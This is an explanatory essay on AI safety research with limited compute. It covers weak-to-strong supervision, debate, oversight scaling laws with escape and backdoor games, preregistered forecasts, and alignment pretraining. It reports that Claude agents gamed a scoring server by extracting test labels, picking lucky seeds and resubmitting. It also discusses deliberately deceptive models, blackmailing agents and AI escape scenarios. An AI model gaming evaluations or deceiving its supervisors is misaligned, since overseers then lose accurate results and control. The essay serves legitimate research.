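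- The student should be a base model, and the researcher should also test it with a simple prompt and no training. If prompting alone does as well as training on the weak labels, the supervisor has contributed nothing.
- Both models should be small enough to fine-tune many times, with at least one other pair to show how the result changes with the gap.
- The researcher has to decide when to stop training without looking at correct labels. A student trained for too long starts to learn its supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to pick the stopping point raised PGR by about 0.10 over using weak ones, which is enough to make an ordinary method look like an advance.

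### A replication on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with downloadable models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It fine-tuned both with rank-8 LoRA, which is well within an academic budget. Four of the 25 language datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. PGR was above zero on the other 21, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or data.

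Improving on it was harder. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its own training data, tried several loss functions, and used probes on the student's activations to replace or filter the weak labels. None of these methods helped consistently. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant.

This is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on Burns and colleagues' curves, and the confidence loss made little difference there either. The loss helped a lot only when the gap between the models was much wider. An academic who tested it only on a 0.5B and an 8B model would probably have dropped it.

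### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this design to test whether AI agents could invent better weak-to-strong methods on their own. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. They picked this pair because the gap was large, the supervisor did better than chance and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The models come from different generations of Qwen, so the gap reflects the student's better training as well as its larger size.

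The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace and could share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. After five more days the agents had reached 0.97, for about $18,000 in computing and model use.

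The agents worked 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in a week of eight-hour days. But $22 an hour is cheap for research. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped. Without one, they soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

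- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted test labels from the server by submitting predictions that differed in a single answer and seeing which version scored higher.
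- On code, they ran the programs against tests of their own, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 comes from a test set that had guided their search. Results on tasks that played no part in the search are better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied on what the student could do before any training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

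Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise.

The details of that method help to explain the failure. It asks the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the student leans each way. It also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. Bayes' rule combines the two into a corrected label. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and picks answer A, but the student gives A a probability of only 20%. The corrected probability of A is

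0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the label changes to B. If the student is undecided, at 50%, the result is 0.70 and the supervisor's label stands. On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model leaned too weakly either way to correct many labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's knowledge. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

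Both explanations are plausible, and a single trial can't separate them. Wen and colleagues report that the trial used a method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, although Anthropic's shorter account describes it as the best method. So nobody has reported how the best method, which scored 0.97, does at production scale. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with the small models, and the agents may have discarded some that would work on larger ones. Anthropic has since had Claude look for fixes to ten categories of alignment failure, a different kind of problem with no weak supervisor.

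### Debate with a less informed judge

Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor's mistakes uncorrected, in the hope that the student will generalise past them. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to improve the supervisor's judgements. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Ideally, a debater will expose a false claim that the judge would have missed.

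A researcher can create the gap by withholding information from the judge. The debaters read a passage and the judge sees only the question and the debate, so all three can be copies of one small model. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts it will be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier study with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

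*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who answered alone, on tasks covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. It also beat the unaided judge on reading tasks where the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

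The mixed results matter more for the long-term problem, because someone supervising a much more capable system may have all the relevant text and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Hiding a passage from the judge doesn't reproduce that difficulty.

These experiments also use a weak model as a stand-in for a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known technologies, with no hidden text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Among AI judges without any instructed beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

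The AI judges started out much more accurate than the people, which left them less room to improve. In other versions, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to begin with a true or a false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained about 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, but Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models didn't improve. A null result with a small AI judge is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail with people.

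### Measuring oversight as a function of the gap

If the gap is what matters, a researcher can vary it and fit a trend, as in a sweep over model sizes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games between a supervisor, the "Guard", and an opponent trying to defeat supervision, the "Houdini". They gave every model a rating in each role using Elo, the system chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

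P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

They then related each game rating to the model's general ability g, using its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They assume that the game rating is flat until g reaches some minimum, rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once more ability no longer helps:

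E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂

The lower flat stretch is the same floor effect seen in benchmark scores. The slope α can differ between the Guard and the Houdini, and this difference determines whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve.

| Game | The Guard's job | Whose rating rises with general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
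| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | Both, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which side is right | The Guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | The Guard's | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, though it is far above the rest. The judge's rating rose with general ability on three question sets but was mostly flat on a fourth, BoolQ. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, though the working ones were no harder to spot.

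The success rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. Supervising a system 400 points more capable in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the overall success rate is 56%. Without the initial advantage, the overall rate is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

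Playing the games requires no model training, so an academic group could repeat them with newer models. The forecasts are less certain than the formula suggests, because they assume that the steps are independent and that neither player's rating levels off, and because the games are much simpler than real supervision.

### Objections and replies

Burns and colleagues themselves raise one of the main objections to weak-to-strong experiments, which is that a small model's mistakes differ from a person's. Future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors. Today's student models have had little training in predicting what small models would say. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which could make the results too optimistic.

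To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by adding it to every prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. They also made sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, such as mistakes only on the longest examples, and PGR varied widely between them. These tests confirm the objection more than they answer it, but anyone with a pair of small models can address it by repeating an experiment with several kinds of error and checking whether a method still works. Burns and colleagues also suggest having young schoolchildren supervise a strong model, which would directly test the effect of human mistakes.

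The other objection is that the student has already seen people do the task. Web text is full of science questions with good answers, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues responded with an experiment on images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. PGR was still around 0.5. This is good evidence that a student can recover knowledge it never saw anyone express as labels. But people can recognise the objects in those pictures, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond human ability.

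A more serious worry is that no student in these experiments is trying to deceive its supervisor. A capable system with its own goals might imitate the supervisor's errors on purpose, or behave well only where the supervisor can check. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes base models that have no long-term goals and therefore no reason to deceive. Debate partly meets the objection, since one side has to argue for a falsehood, and Engels and colleagues instructed their Houdinis to win by deception. But a model following such an instruction may still behave differently from one that deceives for its own reasons. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuning models to act adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with many of the models they tested, which were closed. Academics can fine-tune small open models, so they could train a student to give wrong answers wherever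 its supervisor is likely to be wrong, and measure how far PGR falls.

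## Checking small-scale results on larger models

A sweep over small models, or an experiment with a weak model and a strong one, leads to a prediction about models larger than any the researcher used. The best way to test the prediction is on a larger model, even one still far from the frontier. The researcher should commit to the prediction before running the test, since someone who already knows the result can usually find a curve that passes near it.

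### Fixing the prediction and the pass mark

Preregistration means publishing a prediction, and the rule for judging it, before collecting the data that will test it. For a size sweep, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the trend without the largest model the budget allows.
2. Publish the predicted value for that model, along with its training recipe, the measure and the number of seeds.
3. State a pass mark, meaning the results that would count as confirming the trend.
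4. Train and test the model once, with the stated seeds, and report the result whatever it is.

The pass mark needs the most thought. In the earlier invented example, a line through five models predicted that a held-out 3.2B model would admit ignorance on 39% of unanswerable questions, give or take 9 points. If the pass mark were that interval, 30% to 48%, the model would almost certainly pass even if the trend had levelled off at 36%, so a pass wouldn't show that the trend continues.

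A pass mark of 37.5%, halfway between the two predictions, gives the test some ability to distinguish them. With 2 points of noise per model, a single 3.2B run would pass 23% of the time even if the trend had levelled off, and would fail equally often if the trend had continued. Averaging three seeds cuts both error rates to about 10%. Testing a single 10B model instead, for which the predictions are 42% and 36%, would cut them to about 7% but take more than three times as much compute as the three 3.2B runs. The true error rates are somewhat higher because this calculation ignores uncertainty in the fitted line.

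The researcher should run the test only once. If a wrong trend passes 23% of the time, a researcher who runs the test three times and reports the best result will confirm the trend 54% of the time.

A pass mark taken from a standard confidence interval may also be too strict. In simulations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*Conformalized Scaling Laws*) found that ordinary regression intervals miss the true value too often at compute budgets beyond the fitted range.

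Holding out the largest model makes the fit worse. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the largest of the small runs and see the predictions for two held-out models become less accurate. After the test, the researcher can add the held-out model to the data and refit before predicting anything larger.

### What a failed check can mean

Instability, as well as poor tuning, can make a large run miss a correct forecast. Marin, the project behind Delphi, reused most of its 8B recipe for a 32B model. This mostly worked, but the loss became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000. The team fixed it by changing the architecture to normalise the attention queries and keys.

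Software faults can also cause a miss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an error that appeared when the project moved to GPUs. In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, a faulty calculation made the size of the output layer's weights collapse. A sweep of short runs could easily miss a fault that rare.

Researchers can look for some of these problems at small scale by making the settings slightly too aggressive. In one small Marin model, the gradient of the embedding table had occasional, seemingly harmless spikes to about six times its typical size. Raising the embedding's learning rate by 20% increased the spikes to about 60 times the typical size, and raising it by 40% increased them to about 700 times. The team changed how it trained the embeddings before the large run.

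Predicting the held-out model's pretraining loss as well as its behaviour also helps. If the loss matches its forecast but the behaviour doesn't, the behavioural trend probably changes at larger scale. If neither matches, the researcher should check the training run before drawing any conclusion about scale.

A result that matches the forecast can also mislead. Late in the 32B run, Marin discovered that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. Leaked questions can raise a model's maths score enough to meet a forecast it would otherwise have missed.

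### Marin's loss forecasts

The most impressive preregistered forecast comes from Delphi, a suite of models from Marin. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one of the models, explains the method. At each of several compute budgets, Marin trained models that divided the compute differently between parameters and tokens. The model described there is an extreme case, with 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens. Marin then fitted a scaling law to the small runs and published a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the fit used 300 times less compute than the target run.

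Much of the work went into choosing settings that transfer. The optimiser keeps the norm of each weight matrix at its initial value, so the recipe needs no weight decay. Longer runs use a lower learning rate, scaled by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. At 600 billion tokens, the learning rate is about a fifth of its value at 2.5 billion.

Most of the loss at this scale is irreducible, so an error of 0.2% is larger than it sounds. The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to other models and data gives a rough estimate of 2.04 for the loss of a model like Delphi's largest, of which only 0.22 is reducible. An error of 0.2% is therefore about 2% of the reducible loss, or the effect of changing the compute by about 11%. The prediction is still very accurate, since under the same law the loss falls by 0.38 between the largest scale used in the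 fit and the target, about 90 times the error.

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the 300-fold extrapolation in compute is about 17-fold in model size, which is longer than the eightfold extrapolation in Lourie and colleagues' held-out test but still comparable. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test by predicting the probability of the right answer, then converting it to a score. The 0.2% figure applies only to the loss, not to these scores.

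Marin next trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Training on a trillion tokens again took about 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252, and a summary published with the post reports that the final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25. By the same rough conversion as before, a 1% error corresponds to about 70% more compute, so this forecast is useful but may be much less precise than Delphi's.

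Dial reports that a third model, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss isn't directly comparable with the 129B model's because its training data contained more code, which is easier to predict. Researchers who preregister a loss therefore have to specify the data as well as the model.

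The largest attempt used a model with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active), which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. By the 6pd formula, this took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the public forecast of the model's score on Paloma came from runs 300 times smaller. Paloma measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during training.

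The team changed the data mix during the run and extended the model's context length from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. These changes make the forecast hard to judge. A result worse than the forecast would count against it, but a better one could come from the changes or from an error in the forecast. A clean test requires keeping the recipe fixed until the run ends, or training a second copy without the changes.

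Marin also chooses designs that it expects to behave predictably. Dial says that a forecast is meaningful only if the team is confident that the architecture will scale. Evidence that the two earlier mixture-of-experts models were stable would not have applied to a design that departed from them, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be worth using. Marin's record is strong evidence that researchers can make pretraining loss predictable with a careful recipe, but weaker evidence about an unfamiliar method that nobody has selected for stability.

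An academic group could train any single model near the top of Delphi's fitting range, since 3 × 10^20 FLOP takes between four days and three weeks on a machine with four A100s. The 10^23 FLOP test run is too large for such a group, but Marin has released the held-out models, trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. A researcher can therefore, without training any models, measure a base-model behaviour in the small Delphi models, preregister a prediction for the 25B model and then test that model.

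### Documents about well-behaved AI

Far fewer tests of this kind exist for behaviour than for loss. The most instructive one concerns what models learn from writing about AI. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model trained on them might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on 6.9B-parameter models, pretraining each on 500 billion tokens and then mid-training it on 50 billion.

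They compared ordinary web data with three alternatives. One removed most discussion of AI. The other two added invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly in one dataset and well in the other. The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some appeal for an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Tice and colleagues generated documents about scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They held out the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect generalised.

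| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also persisted after all the models were post-trained on the same example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. General capability fell by at most 4 points on average across seven benchmarks.

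Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or nearly seven months on a four-GPU machine. But adding the documents only during mid-training, the last 10% of base-model training, gave most of the benefit, so a company could try the idea on an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and left a third copy as it was. They then gave all three reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

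The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, especially on the textbook questions, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9B models had.

The pattern mostly disappeared in seven chat tests. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. Training on aligned documents gave better results in a blackmail scenario, and training on misaligned documents gave better results on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both copies did at least as well as the untouched one on all seven. In agent tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly.

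OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained on misaligned documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary data.

It would be easy to conclude that the method works at 6.9B and fails on larger models. But the two studies differ in much more than size:

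| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9B parameters | Similar to o4-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published |
| Invented documents | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| When the model saw them | Throughout pretraining and mid-training | After pretraining |
| Other text in the mix | About 99% | None |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, with safety examples | Reasoning training, with no safety examples |
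| Main tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, with reasoning first, plus chat and agent tests |

Any of these differences could have weakened the effect. OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that training on the documents earlier might work better. The untouched copy also scored high on the two-choice questions, which left less room for improvement.

The most important result in OpenAI's study is that the effect didn't carry over from one kind of test to another. Scale can't explain this, because the study used the same three models in every test. The result shows that answers to questions close to the training documents can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The 6.9B models might show the same weakness in conversations and agent tasks.

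A group with a modest budget could test how much of the difference remains when model size is closer to being the only variable. Tice and colleagues share their models and data, and training a 6.9B model on 340 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a day on four A100s. The group could then give that model OpenAI's reasoning training and chat tests. The reasoning training would add to the cost, and 6.9B models may be too weak for some of the agent tests.

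### Fixes for ten alignment failures

Anthropic checked a larger set of safety methods in August 2026, though over a smaller increase in model size. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would fix one failure at a time in models of 2B to 7B parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or instruction-following.

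For each failure, Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, then applied the best one to a larger model.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | Model used in the search | Larger model | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2× |
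| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2× |

All ten fixes still helped on the larger model. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different family. Success in those cases is stronger evidence than success within a single family, though a failure would have been hard to interpret because both size and family had changed.

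Before training, each agent in the study had to write a short paper describing its method, the reasons for it and the data. The system locked the text until the result came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. But nobody had to predict how well a method would work on the larger model, so the check was only whether it still did better than no method. Chen and colleagues had also selected the methods on the same benchmark they used for the larger models, which may favour methods that happen to suit it. They didn't use their separate test, a series of automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, to select methods.

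The agent runs also show why repeated attempts are a problem. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, and one common form of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

They also tried the approach on a far more capable model. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. This is encouraging for automated research, but the agent worked directly on the large model, so the trial mainly tests the search procedure and is weaker evidence that a fix found on a 2B model would work on Opus. The earlier Sonnet 4 trial did test a method carried over from small models, but its gain was within the noise. Chen and colleagues also point out that scores on ten known failures don't measure a model's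 overall alignment.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What researchers predicted | How far they extrapolated | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The final loss, published in advance | 300× in compute, about 17× in parameters | The loss, to within 0.2% |
| Marin's 129B model | A loss of 2.252, published in advance | To a run of 10^23 FLOP | The loss, to within 1% |
| Documents about aligned AI | Fewer misaligned choices, with no stated amount | To a model of unpublished size | The effect on similar questions, but not in most chat and agent tests |
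| Fixes for ten failures | An improvement over the original model | 1.8× to 4.7× in parameters | An improvement in all ten cases |

The loss forecasts covered a larger increase in scale and were more exact. Marin predicted a number, so it would have had to report a miss of even a few percent. The safety studies predicted only that their methods would still help, which can be true even if most of the benefit disappears at the larger size. Comparing the share of the gap closed at each size would be a stricter test of Anthropic's fixes, and researchers could set a minimum share in advance.

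The effect in OpenAI's study faded when only the test changed, so a safety researcher with a fixed budget may do better to try a method on a small model in conversations and agent tasks before paying for a larger one. If the effect disappears there, the researcher can conclude that the original claim was too broad without using a larger model. If it survives, they can preregister how much of it they expect to remain at the next model size.

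## How much research without frontier compute can still establish

Companies, academics and independent researchers disagree about how much of safety research requires a frontier model. The answer affects where a new researcher should work, what kind of computing funders should pay for, and how much safety research would lose if companies slowed down.

### Three positions

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. People who hold this view argue that some dangers, such as deliberate deception, appear only in very capable models, and that some safety techniques work only on them. If they are right, research on models far behind the frontier has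 limited value.

Anthropic's own research now mixes small and large models more than it used to. In 2026, its automated researchers did most of their searching on small open models and tried only a few of the results on Anthropic's own large models.

*Compute Cluster*, from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, states that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and offers researchers free use of 80 A100 GPUs. A 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy all 80 GPUs for more than a century, so the offer helps people study large open-weight models but not build frontier ones.

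The opposite position is that theory and weaker models are enough for most safety work, and that more capable models add danger faster than they add understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly supported this position in a 2023 essay for *Time*, arguing that progress in capabilities was far ahead of progress in alignment. His claim is slightly different, because alignment research could be far behind and still need strong models.

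A third position is that the answer depends on the subfield. A September 2026 analysis reached this conclusion from counts across 521 safety papers and blog posts.

### What published safety research needed

The 521 works in the analysis came from three annual reviews of technical AI safety, and nearly all appeared between 2019 and 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each work and classified whether its central result had depended on frontier capability. Using a frontier model somewhere in the experiments didn't by itself count as dependence. The model scored 477 works and left the other 44 unscored because there was too little evidence.

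| What the central result needed | All 477 works | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but weren't necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier capability or access | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The last column covers works in the top quarter by citations per year. Thirteen works needed the frontier, and seven of those were among the most cited. If frontier dependence were unrelated to citations, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Of the works with known affiliations, frontier companies took part in 36% overall but 52% of the most cited. Both results favour Anthropic's position, although a company's fame attracts citations whatever models it used.

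The need for stronger models varies widely by subfield. A non-frontier model was enough for all 43 works on theory, and most needed no model at all. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 86.5% of 104 works needed no more than a non-frontier model. In evaluations, stronger models materially helped 62.5% of the works. Control and monitoring, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, had the largest share of frontier-dependent work, at 8.9%. This makes sense, because a researcher can't learn much about a safeguard by testing it on a model too weak to attack it.

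Highly cited work also tended to combine open and closed models. Of the works that used identifiable models, 64% used both kinds and 26% used only open-weight models. Among the most cited, those shares were 72% and 13%. An academic group can do this at fairly low cost by running the main experiment on open models and testing the resulting behaviour in closed models through paid APIs.

### How far to trust the count

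The classifier agreed with hand labels on five of ten works. Each disagreement was by one step on a four-point scale, and none involved frontier dependence, so this check provides almost no evidence about the 13 works that matter most. A more useful check ran the classifier on 100 works with three sets of instructions. The standard instructions and a stricter set found no frontier-dependent works, while a set that favoured finding them found five. Frontier dependence therefore looks rare under any of these definitions, but the 2.7% estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

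A bigger problem is that the count covers only published research. Suppose a university group wants to test whether a frontier model behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is monitoring it, but can't get the necessary access. The group will probably choose another project, and the count will not include the one it abandoned. Companies also keep some of their research private, and that research is probably the most dependent on frontier models. Both omissions make frontier access look less necessary than it is.

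The classification also depended on whether a work had established its central result, which is a weaker test than whether the result holds at the frontier. For example, the classifier put a study of AI agents that resort to blackmail in the middle category because DeepSeek-R1, a model behind the frontier, did so in 79% of trials. That is plenty of evidence that the behaviour exists, but it doesn't give the rate for any other model. Another work in the data proposed a defence against unforeseen failures and tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat and two smaller networks. The classifier reasonably counted the method as established without frontier access. A company considering the defence would still have to test it on its own model, because the result may not carry over. OpenAI, for example, had trouble reproducing the effect of documents about well-behaved AI.

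Finally, the classifier compared each model with the best one available when the work appeared. It counted OpenAI's 2024 study of deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, as frontier-dependent because the experiments used the new reasoning model o1. Today a researcher could try something similar on an open-weight reasoning model. So the frontier-dependent share may have fallen from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025 partly because the models available to outsiders became good enough for more questions. The fall doesn't mean that safety research stopped benefiting from more capable models.

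The count is good evidence that outsiders can do a lot of publishable safety research, but much weaker evidence that they can do the research that matters most for frontier systems.

### Compute and influence

Another question is whether researchers with less compute have lost influence. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute relative to others of their time. Academic groups built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 without partners, and universities built one.

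Academics responded by studying what companies released. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the number of papers about Google's BERT, an open language model from 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that universities would lose the ability to scrutinise the most important models, and recommended that publicly funded computing prioritise interpretability, safety and security. Their data end before ChatGPT and the large open-weight models that followed, so the data describe how the divide arose better than its current effects.

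Chen and colleagues later measured influence directly in 13,921 language-technology papers and found that hardware was far more concentrated than recognition. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by reported GPU capability had 84 to 90% of the total capability, but only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. After adjusting for year, venue and topic, they found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a 3.5-point rise in a paper's citation percentile. By that estimate, a group that moved from four A100s to 400 could expect its papers to go from the 50th percentile to the 57th.

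This is encouraging for academics, but it is weak evidence about the frontier. Very few of the papers used anything like a company's training cluster, so the study mostly compares small budgets with slightly larger ones. The study also includes only papers that reported their hardware, and a paper may be widely cited even if its result fails on larger models.

Researchers across science mostly use small models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly three quarters of the pretrained models adopted in scientific papers in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. The average model built that year was 6.9 times as large as the average one adopted, plausibly because larger models cost more and are technically harder to work with. Papers that used models ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjustment for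 year and field. This evidence is only suggestive, as Trišović and colleagues acknowledge, because well-funded groups can afford larger models and also tend to attract more citations for other reasons.

### Whether small experiments find the important methods

Another test is whether the most important methods in machine learning came from small experiments. If they did, a researcher with little compute can hope to find the next one.

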